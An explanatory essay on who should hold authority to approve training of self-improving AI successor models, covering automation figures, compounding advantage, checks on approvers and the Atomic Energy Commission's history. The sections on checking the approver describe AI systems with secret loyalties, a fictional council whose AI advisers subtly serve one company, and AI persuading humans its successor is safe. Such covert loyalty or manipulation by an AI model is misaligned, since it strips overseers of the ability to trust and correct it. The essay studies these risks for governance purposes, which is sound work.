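# Who Approves Self-Improving AI, and the Danger of Concentrated Power

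## What it means to approve the training of a successor model

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build their most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, in generations. A successor model is a new model meant to replace or surpass the current one. Until recently all the developers were human, but in 2026 AI systems write much of the code at the leading companies and carry out a growing part of the research. Automated AI research means AI systems designing, running and judging the experiments that improve AI. If each generation comes to do much of the work of building a better one, researchers call the resulting loop recursive self-improvement.

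Many people want a human decision before each turn of that loop. Approval authority is the power to permit, delay or forbid the training of a successor model, and the approver is the person or body that holds it. Nobody holds this authority over the whole industry today. The worry about concentrated power starts here, because anyone who did hold it would have a say over which companies and governments could build the most advanced AI.

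### From research to release

A frontier model passes through six stages, which overlap in practice. At each stage, a rule could require the company to get a decision before continuing.

1. Research. Staff and AI agents try out changes to the model's design, data and training methods, mostly in small experiments. There is no single moment of commitment, so a rule would have to govern the conditions of the work, for instance how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems run unsupervised.
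2. Pre-training. The company commits a very large number of chips, for weeks or months, to a run in which the model learns to predict text and other data. The start of this run is the most natural place to require permission, because it is expensive and the company plans it well ahead.
3. Later training, or post-training. From worked examples and from rewards for good answers, the model learns to follow instructions, solve long problems and act as an agent. The company can do this many times over on one pre-trained model, and a rule could require permission for each large round.
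4. Testing. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities and for misbehavior. They can begin on saved copies of the unfinished model, so a bad result can be grounds for stopping a run as well as for holding back a product.
5. Internal use. The company's own staff put the model to work, often before any customer has it. A decision could come here, above all before the model starts on research for the next one.
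6. Release. Customers get access through an app or a programming interface, or the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) for anyone to download.

Recursive self-improvement doesn't require release, because a company can use a model internally for the research that produces its successor. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. According to the abstract, 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The results section gives a lower figure, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. The usual reasons were that releasing a model helps competitors and that serving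 customers takes chips away from research. Those who expected release mostly said that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors.

### Four powers that are easy to confuse

The power to approve training before it starts is the strongest of these powers, because a refusal means the model is never built. It is also the one its holder uses with the least information. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists, so the approver has to judge from forecasts, the previous model and the company's safety plans.

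A decision to halt training rests on better evidence than a decision to permit it, because whoever holds the power to halt can test saved copies of the model during the run. Halting also requires much closer access, since someone must see the results as they arrive and have the authority to leave expensive chips idle because of them. Approval authority includes both the power to permit training and the power to halt it.

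Release approval is the power to permit or forbid giving a finished model to users. The US government's reviews of new models in 2026 concern release. Evidence about a model is most complete at this stage, but the model can already be stolen. The company may also already be using it to build the next one, and could continue to do so even if the government refused every release.

An audit without a veto lets an outsider inspect a company and publish findings, but not stop anything. The most searching example so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed some fifteen employees and went through internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models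 About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed this evidence, and did. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety partway through the assessment, and that METR acknowledged it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Even an unpaid auditor in that position depends on the goodwill of the company it audits.

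### How far automation has gone

The published figures measure at least three different things: how much of the code AI writes, how fast the models improve, and how much faster the researchers work.

AI writes over 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which draws on the company's October safety report. The share of code changes in which AI did around three quarters of the work rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

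A company can hand most of its programming to AI and see a much smaller change in the pace of its research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that where the other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding cannot raise total output beyond a fixed limit. Suppose a researcher spends half their time choosing experiments and reading results, and every piece of code needs its share of that time. Even if writing code took no time, output would at most double. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute the assumptions, but the arithmetic shows how coding can speed up much more than research does.

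METR tried to measure that pace at Anthropic using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. It is much less sure of its guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and outsiders cannot check that guess because so much of the supporting evidence is missing. The index also covers tasks with clear answers,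 which AI does best.

A body that saw only what companies release would have missed the acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that with public models alone, one could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump, but that the case for acceleration becomes clear once the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

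What does a doubling imply about the researchers? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out step by step. Cotra is at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Capability depends on "effective compute" *E*, the product of training compute *C* and a multiplier *A* for how well the algorithms use it:

*E* = *A* × *C*

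The growth rate of *E* is the sum of the growth rates of *A* and *C*. If *A* and *C* had been growing equally fast and *C* keeps its old pace, *A* must grow three times as fast as before to double the growth rate of *E*. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. Improving algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so a factor of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times the labor. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate for today to about 10 times the labor. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

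The agreement between those last two numbers is weak evidence that they are right, because each step of the calculation rests on a simplified model, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Self-reports are weak evidence too. In reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people are bad at judging their own speed-up. A large speed-up also doesn't mean that AI can do the research without humans. In the November assessment, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life." Mowshowitz reports an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude, Anthropic's model, leads the company's research by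 mid-2027.

Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D," though it also found that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. In an interview on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster launches. Part of the conflict arises because the report was describing the speed of the whole process, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he stopped short of claiming that the loop runs by itself. Still, the interview would have given an approver good reason to step in, and the report would have given little.

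### The demand for human approval, and the runs it would cover

An early and prominent statement of the demand came from a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. A red line here is a limit that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), states that AI systems should be able to copy or improve themselves only with "explicit human approval and assistance." This includes creating "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities," which would cover successor models.

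The signatories did not specify which human must approve. Either an engineer at the company who starts the run or a government minister would satisfy the wording. The signatories also wanted governments to register large training runs and to have means of controlling the "distribution and operation" of dangerous models. Registration lets a government know about a run in advance, but does not by itself let anyone forbid it. Control over distribution is a form of approval of release rather than of training.

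It is hard to say in advance which training runs would produce a model with "similar or greater abilities" and so need permission, because abilities show only once training is under way. A rule that applies beforehand therefore needs a proxy. Training compute is the obvious one, since a company knows roughly how much it will use. But as algorithms improve, a run below any fixed compute threshold will produce a stronger model each year. A test based on how much of the work AI did has problems too. Requiring permission whenever AI wrote most of the code would cover every new model at Google, while requiring it only when AI worked alone would cover none of them.

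Model families make it even harder to define a successor. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, 2026, and a rule would have to specify whether they counted as one successor or four. A company can also train one large model, keep it in-house, and use it to train smaller, cheaper ones, a technique called distillation. Additional post-training can also make a model more capable without a new pre-training run.

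The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had much the same trouble. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, yet they split over whether red lines were a good idea. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but may have little to do with a runaway loop, while nobody knows how to measure "autonomous self-improvement," which is the actual danger. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and some thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Interviewees also worried that a line could be drawn so early that it blocks useful work, or too late to be useful.

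Several interviewees preferred mandatory reporting, which would let outsiders see the work but not stop it. One former frontier-lab researcher, however, saw merit in crude rules, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy." A crude rule gives the approver less power to abuse than a vague one, which lets the approver decide case by case who needs permission. The sample was small and not random (the interviewers approached 182 people), and the interviews took place before the acceleration that METR measured, but the difficulties of definition do not depend on the sample or the timing.

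### Who decides today

For now the companies mostly decide for themselves. President Donald Trump's administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The bills in Congress that would license or block models have not become law. Each leading company works under its own safety framework, a published policy that sets thresholds of ability or risk and the steps to take when a model reaches them.

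Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold specifically for automated research, called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarizes the version in force since July 2026, the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

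There was a similar disagreement over the summer's models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish that opinion but had no power to act on it. Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds the data and decides whether its models have crossed it. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models. At the time, METR's staff were inside Anthropic collecting the evidence that the company's own pace had doubled.

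## The argument that the approver gains outsized power

Drug regulators decide which medicines companies may sell, and few people fear that a drug regulator will come to dominate a country. The argument that an approver of AI training would be different rests on five premises:

1. Progress at the frontier runs through the training of successor models, with AI doing much of the work.
2. Gains compound, so an early advantage lasts or grows.
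3. The approver can treat applicants differently.
4. Nobody can reach the frontier without passing through the approver's gate.
5. Nobody effectively checks the approver.

If all five premises hold, the approver can choose which companies and countries have the most advanced AI, and can demand something in return for its permission. Two of the premises, the role of training and the compounding of gains, are facts about the technology that a legislature can't change. The other three depend heavily on how a government sets up the approver.

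### How much progress runs through training

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It estimates that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the companies employ now. Software improvements can go back into the research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

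This progress may not all pass through training runs that an approver would see. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several ways AI can improve its successors. AI can make pre-training faster or more effective, but it can also design better chips, fine-tune its own weights or rewrite its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

An approver with authority over pre-training alone would therefore control only some of the routes. The premise holds much better if the approver controls every large training run and the computing power used for automated research. The narrower approver would have less power to abuse, but it would also have no control over much of the progress that worries people.

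### What a three-month delay is worth

Suppose that two labs are equal today and that each doubles its research output every six months. An approver lets one continue and holds the other back for three months. (The numbers are an illustration and describe no real company.) When the hold ends, the favored lab's output has grown by a factor of 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, while the delayed lab's output has not grown at all. If output doubles every two months, the same hold produces a lead of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. In general:

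*lead* = 2^(*length of delay* / *doubling time*)

After the hold, the delayed lab follows the same path as its rival, three months later. The rival's lead at any moment therefore equals its growth over the previous three months. Under steady exponential growth, the rival stays ahead by the same proportion. The lead widens if the growth rate rises and shrinks if returns diminish.

Ord discusses a simple equation that covers all three cases:

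d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the level of capability (in this illustration, research output), *k* is a constant, and *r* determines how strongly present capability contributes to further progress. Growth is exponential when *r* is 1, slower when *r* is smaller, and faster when *r* is larger. The table applies the equation to the two labs, which both start out doubling their output every six months. Each entry is the favored lab's output divided by the delayed lab's, and the months count from the start of the hold.

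| Growth | After 3 months (end of hold) | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns (*r* = 0.5) | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| Steady exponential (*r* = 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Accelerating (*r* = 1.5) | 1.46 | 1.60 | 2.45 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI companies have already used: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the ratio of model size to training data. Progress accelerates only if the extra research labor from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues express this balance as the returns to research effort, which has the same threshold of 1 as Ord's exponent. They cite Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.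 If returns stayed that high after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

It is very uncertain whether that condition holds. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if the computing power for experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unknown whether it must. Some tasks may also resist automation for a long time. *Efficiency vs Capability* models research as limited by whichever is slower, the growth of effective compute or the decline in the share of tasks that only humans can do.

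Taken literally, the equation in the bottom row of the table gives infinite output after about 17 months. Ord shows that this can't happen if the generation time, the time from one AI system to the next, stays above some minimum, although growth can still be faster than exponential. A mandatory review of fixed length would set such a minimum for every lab that had to undergo it. The review would also cause a larger delay relative to a lab's pace as the technology sped up. Three months is half a generation for a lab that builds a successor every six months, but three generations for a lab that builds one every month.

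The illustration overstates how far a hold sets a lab back in one respect. A lab that can't start a training run can still run small experiments, sell its existing models and prepare the next run, so it would lose less than three months of progress. On the other hand, a leader can use a temporary advantage to buy more chips or lobby for restrictions on its competitors. A lead of 1.4 is an ordinary commercial advantage. Compounding makes the approver unusually powerful only if doubling times become very short, if growth accelerates for a sustained period, or if the approver repeatedly delays the same lab.

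### Unequal treatment at a chokepoint

An approver can create a three-month gap without refusing anyone, by asking one applicant for another round of tests and dealing with a competitor's application first. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of pacing automated research, but warn that poorly designed ones could let a government slow the work at every company except a favored one.

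In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) study this kind of power in international finance and on the internet. Global networks tend to develop a few hubs that almost everyone has to use. Banks, for instance, arrange international transfers through a messaging service called SWIFT. A state with authority over a hub can limit or penalize other parties' use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Because everyone must pass through a chokepoint, whoever controls it can reward, punish and set terms. The state can also collect the information that flows through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else.

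An approver of training could delay a company's work and would also see its confidential material. To judge an application, it would need the company's plans and safety evidence, and perhaps access to the unfinished model. Leaking that material to a competitor could do as much damage as a delay.

Farrell and Newman write about states, but *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the idea for any "actor" that can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, so the actor could be a private panel or a ministry.

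A state that controls a hub also needs legal and regulatory institutions suited to using it. The United States and its allies could cut targets off from financial messaging. But Farrell and Newman found that on the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for making them shut other countries out. Similarly, an agency has a much weaker chokepoint if it must take applications in order and can't invent new conditions for each one.

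An approver could gain some control over the most advanced AI even without chips, researchers or models of its own. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so stopping one puts another ahead. Any company that will need permission next year also has a reason to please the approver this year, and the approver could ask for early access to a model or for silence on a political matter. The approver has less power if it delays every company equally, because it then gains no ally with superior AI. Its veto can't build a project, and even a company it favors might grow strong enough to ignore it. The danger is greatest when the approver also owns or directs a lab, because it can then hold others back while it builds.

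### Ways round the gate

Chokepoints lose their power when people can avoid them. Farrell and Newman note that the international oil market is too diversified to have a single point of control. They also argue that heavy use of a chokepoint encourages others to find alternatives. After the United States moved to exclude the Chinese firm ZTE from global supply chains, China's government rethought its reliance on foreign chips. European policymakers responded to American sanctions by exploring ways to finance trade outside the US financial system.

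An approver in one country would face this problem from the start. Foreign labs don't need its permission, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. With that lag, the best closed models' output would be about 1.6 times that of open models if output doubles every six months, and 4 times if it doubles every two months. Open models therefore weaken the approver's power much less when progress is fast, unless the lag gets shorter.

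Chips are harder to get than model weights. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing power. An approver that could cut off chips would be much harder to avoid than one that relied on a single country's licensing law.

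Foreign rivals also put pressure on the approver itself. A government that holds back its own labs may lose the lead to another country and still suffer the risks of what that country builds. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyzes the problem as a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Each either starts recursive self-improvement or refrains. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who starts and nothing to the other, and each start does expected damage *d* to both. If the damage adds up, a player's results are as follows:

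| | Other player starts | Other player refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Player starts** | 1 − 2*d* | 1 − *d* |
| **Player refrains** | −*d* | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, starting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and subtracts *d*, so a self-interested player starts whenever *d* is below 1. But if both start and *d* is above 1/2, both end up worse off than if neither had. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when *d* is between 1/2 and 1. At *d* = 3/4, for example, two players who both start get −1/2 each, and a player who refrains alone gets −3/4. At *d* = 1/4, both gain if both start. At *d* = 3/2, starting hurts even the player who starts, so a self-interested player who sees the risk correctly will refrain without an approver.

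In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a national approver that stops only its own country's labs lowers that country's payoff from −1/2 to −3/4. To avoid this, the approver would need authority over both players or a binding agreement with its foreign counterpart. The hardest trade-off in the argument is that an approval requirement nobody can avoid does the most for safety but also gives the most power to whoever controls it.

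Conitzer also considers the opposite assumption, that the damage doesn't accumulate. Recursive self-improvement may be catastrophic whoever starts it, or harmless whoever starts it, so a second start adds no risk. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one is lighting candles anyway, the other gains no safety by sitting in the dark. At *d* = 3/2, two outcomes are then stable, one where both light candles and one where neither does, and both tenants prefer the second. Each needs only good evidence that the other's candles are out, not a landlord with power over them both. If AI is like this, two national approvers that could verify each other's decisions might be enough.

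The analysis can't show which game countries are playing. Conitzer thinks nobody understands the risks well enough to say, and describes the single decision to start as a convenient abstraction.

### Who could check the approver

Courts, legislatures and the press restrain most regulators. Chan and colleagues argue that checks of this kind work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, and that an intelligence explosion could end that condition. The research organization Forethought has worked out in more detail how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published in April of that year, identifies three risk factors:

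- Singular loyalty. Leaders replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey one person, who then no longer needs other people's cooperation.
- Secret loyalty. AI systems appear to serve an institution while covertly serving someone else.
- Exclusive access. A few people have the use of AI far better than anyone else's at tasks such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

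The three risks reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive with exclusive access to superior AI could hide a secret loyalty from auditors who have only weaker systems. All three risks require AI much more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published, and the loyalty risks also depend on governments and armies giving AI important roles.

Approval authority most directly affects exclusive access. If an approver holds back every lab but one, that lab's leaders will have abilities that nobody else has. Forethought expects that a delay of months could mean an enormous gap once progress accelerates. It also notes that a leading company could extend its lead by lobbying for restrictions on competitors. Such lobbying, if it succeeds, is a form of capture, in which the approver comes to serve those it oversees, or another narrow interest, instead of the public.

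*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, includes a fictional example in which the US government brings all American AI development under an Oversight Council of officials and lab executives. The leading company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Those systems then subtly advance Apex's interests in ways that less advanced models can't detect. The story doesn't show how likely this is, but it illustrates a plausible weakness, which is that an approver without its own technical resources has to get them from the companies it oversees.

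Outside overseers could have the same weakness. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines an extreme case in which a superintelligent AI holds public authority. Rost finds that normally independent checks would begin to fail together, because each relies on people who can judge the AI's decisions. The courts and the legislature would face a milder version of this problem if a human approver had far better AI than they did.

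However, an approver of training doesn't have to be beyond challenge. A legislature can create a right of appeal and pay for independent technical staff. Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration as a small group using AI to disempower most people and entrenching itself so deeply that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. Outsized power over AI companies would fall short of that, especially if a court could overrule the approver.

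Some people accept that an approver would be powerful but think having none would be worse, because the heads of AI companies would then hold the same power. Forethought warns that chief executives could demand unmonitored access to the best models, direct computing power to their own projects, and replace employees who might have objected. Outsiders might not notice because, according to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report.

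Which arrangement concentrates power more depends on how many labs are near the front. While several are close together, their chief executives limit one another's power, and a single approver would have power over them all. If one lab pulls far ahead, rivals no longer constrain its chief executive, and an approver able to halt training may be the best check left. 80,000 Hours thinks either could happen, since a feedback loop could give one developer a lasting advantage or could die out and let the others catch up. Even with an approver, a chief executive keeps their power inside the company. If the two work together and neither answers to anyone else, the country is worse off than with either alone.

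### Power that nobody can contest

An approver should be judged by what it could do as well as by how it has behaved so far. A theory of freedom developed chiefly by the philosopher Philip Pettit explains why. Pettit holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis," as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave has a good deal of freedom if freedom means only the absence of interference, but on Pettit's account the master still dominates him, because the master could start whipping him tomorrow. An approver that had granted every application so far would likewise dominate the companies if it could refuse the next one for any reason or none.

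Discretion alone doesn't amount to domination. Congress gives the Federal Reserve a great deal of discretion, but the Fed's power is not arbitrary as long as it is held to a shared understanding of its goals and the means it may use. Some philosophers think power is controlled by effective rules and procedures known to everyone concerned, while others think the people affected must control it. Pettit illustrates the second, democratic view with Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her when she pleads for it, but only on terms she chose. A society could likewise appoint an approver to stop itself from rushing into something dangerous, provided it could still change the terms.

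Pettit rejects the criticism that non-domination just means security against interference. He argues that a very benevolent master offers that security and is still a master, so the remedy is to reduce the master's power, not to improve his character. A harder problem in applying the idea to AI is that freedom from arbitrary power is one good among several. If a runaway self-improvement loop threatened catastrophe, people might reasonably accept an approver with somewhat arbitrary power rather than no approver, but they would still have reason to want the same protection with less uncontrolled power.

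Pettit holds that power is contestable only if decision-makers give reasons that are open to public debate, everyone has an equal opportunity to object, and impartial forums exist to hear the objections. Rost adds, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, that someone must be able to impose consequences for poor performance.

### Six questions for judging an approver

These requirements, together with the delay calculation, lead to six questions to ask about anyone who holds or seeks approval authority.

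1. Who appoints it? If the companies choose the approver, capture is likely. If a president chooses it alone, the risk is state monopolization, in which a government uses approval authority to become the only actor able to develop the most advanced AI.
2. By what standard does it decide? A published standard and written reasons let outsiders compare the treatment of one applicant with that of another. If the law asks only whether a model is "safe enough," almost any decision will fit.
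3. On whose evidence? An approver that sees only what the applicant chooses to show it can be misled without anyone breaking a rule. Conitzer raises a further worry, that humans will stop understanding the process and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. If experienced judges already tend to defer to simple computer-generated risk scores in bail decisions, people will find it much harder to resist a superhuman system's case for its successor.
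4. Within what time? Without a deadline, the approver can do most of the damage of a refusal by saying nothing. The law also has to specify what happens when the deadline passes. If silence means yes, applicants gain from burying the approver in paperwork, and if silence means no, the deadline protects nobody.
5. Who can appeal? A company that has received a refusal is the obvious candidate, but Pettit's requirement of equal opportunity extends to people who object to an approval. The appeal must also be quick. If output doubles every two months, a lab that wins its case after a year faces a rival that has grown 64-fold.
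6. Who can remove it? The power to dismiss the approver must rest with identifiable people who don't depend on its favor. Rost adds a condition that older regulators rarely had to meet: using the power to override must not require greater abilities than the overriding body has. A legislature that needed the approver's own AI to tell whether the approver had failed would not meet it.

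## The US Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1974

The United States government has taken sole control of a new technology within its borders once before. From January 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, owned the country's nuclear material and nearly all the plants that could make it. The Commission decided who could build nuclear facilities and who could use them, so in AI terms it held both approval authority and release approval. Congress opened the technology to private companies in 1954 and broke up the Commission in 1974.

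### The monopoly of 1946

President Harry Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on August 1, 1946, a year after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its central provision gave the Commission ownership of all fissile material in the country, including any that private researchers might make later. Fissile material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb or a reactor. The Commission could lend it to laboratories and hospitals, but never enough for one applicant to make a weapon, and it had to take the material back from anyone who ignored the safety rules.

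The Commission also became the only lawful owner of plants that produced fissile material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It could license companies to use nuclear energy only if the process produced no fissile material. Ordinary uranium reactors make plutonium as they run, so this condition ruled out private nuclear power stations.

The secrecy rules covered more than government documents. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using it to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. The rules applied no matter who had produced the data, so a university physicist's calculation could be secret from the moment it was written down. Lawyers later called such information "born secret." Anyone who passed on restricted data in order to injure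 the United States could face the death penalty. Congress also forbade any exchange of information with other countries, including wartime allies, about industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed.

Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for weapons or for making fissile material. They had to report such inventions to the Commission, usually within 60 days, and could ask for an award. For other nuclear inventions, the Commission could let its licensees use a patent for a reasonable royalty, and no court could stop them. Licensees had to share technical information that would help others do similar work. The Commission could therefore shut people out and see what everyone was doing, which are the two powers that Farrell and Newman found at the hubs of networks.

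Congress worried about private monopoly but not government monopoly. It told the Commission to issue licenses on a nonexclusive basis and to refuse or restrict any license that might help a company dominate the field.

### Who could overrule the commissioners

The President appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent. They served staggered five-year terms and could hold no other job, and the Act let the President remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The armed forces had a liaison committee that could take complaints to the President, whose decision was final. The Commission could make bombs only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year.

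Congress's main check on the Commission was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from the same party in either group. Every bill on nuclear energy went to this committee, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed." Before licensing a new civilian use, the Commission had to report on the use's likely social, political, economic and international effects and wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. This gave Congress time to change the law before the Commission issued the first license.

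The courts could review the Commission's decisions as they did those of other agencies, but anyone challenging a decision needed the evidence behind it, and in this field much of the evidence was secret. Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, describes the agency's power and independence as "extraordinary." Its staff were also exempt from the civil service rules.

The Commission's control over information also gave it power over the people who needed it. Nobody could work with restricted data until the FBI had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had cleared them. Without a clearance, a physicist could not advise the government on weapons or take part in much of the country's nuclear research.

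J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In 1949 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, the Commission's panel of outside scientists, when it recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, then a commissioner, argued for the weapon, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. By 1954 Strauss was chairman of the Commission, and that June it voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer his clearance, citing his past associations with Communists and defects in his character. Oppenheimer's lawyers had been unable to see some of the classified evidence.

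On December 16, 2022, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm annulled the Commission's 1954 decision against Oppenheimer. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), the process was flawed and broke the Commission's own regulations. The correction came 68 years after the decision, and Oppenheimer had died in 1967. The case shows that an approver can silence opposition without refusing anyone a license, because deciding who may see the evidence can also determine which experts are in a position to criticize the approver.

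### How the Commission became a promoter

The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly when it tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and within a few years American officials were also worrying about a race to develop civilian nuclear power. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, finds that the country had no immediate need for nuclear electricity. Officials felt urgency mostly because they feared losing prestige and scientific leadership to Britain and, above all, the Soviet Union. President Dwight Eisenhower also wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses.

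Congress replaced the law in 1954. The new Act ended the government's monopoly on civilian nuclear technology but left the government in control of nuclear material.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Government only | Companies could own them, with a license |
| Fissile material | Government property | Still government property, on loan to licensees |
| Technical data | Secret unless the Commission released it | Much wider access for companies |
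| Other countries | No exchange on industrial uses | Exchange of technology possible |

The Commission now had to encourage companies to build reactors and protect the public from those reactors, while continuing to make weapons. Companies hesitated because they saw no quick profits in nuclear power and nobody could rule out a serious accident. To persuade them, the Commission offered to do free research in its own laboratories, subsidize research in theirs, and waive fuel-use charges for seven years.

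The Joint Committee wanted even faster progress. In 1956 two of its Democratic members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, introduced a bill to make the Commission build six pilot plants itself. The bill narrowly failed, but the threat of such a law remained. The commissioners wanted private industry to build the plants, so they were under pressure to show that companies were making progress. Commissioner Willard Libby feared that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

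The law required the Commission to help the nuclear industry grow, and the legislators who oversaw it complained that growth was too slow. This differs from the usual picture of regulatory capture, in which companies gradually win over an independent regulator.

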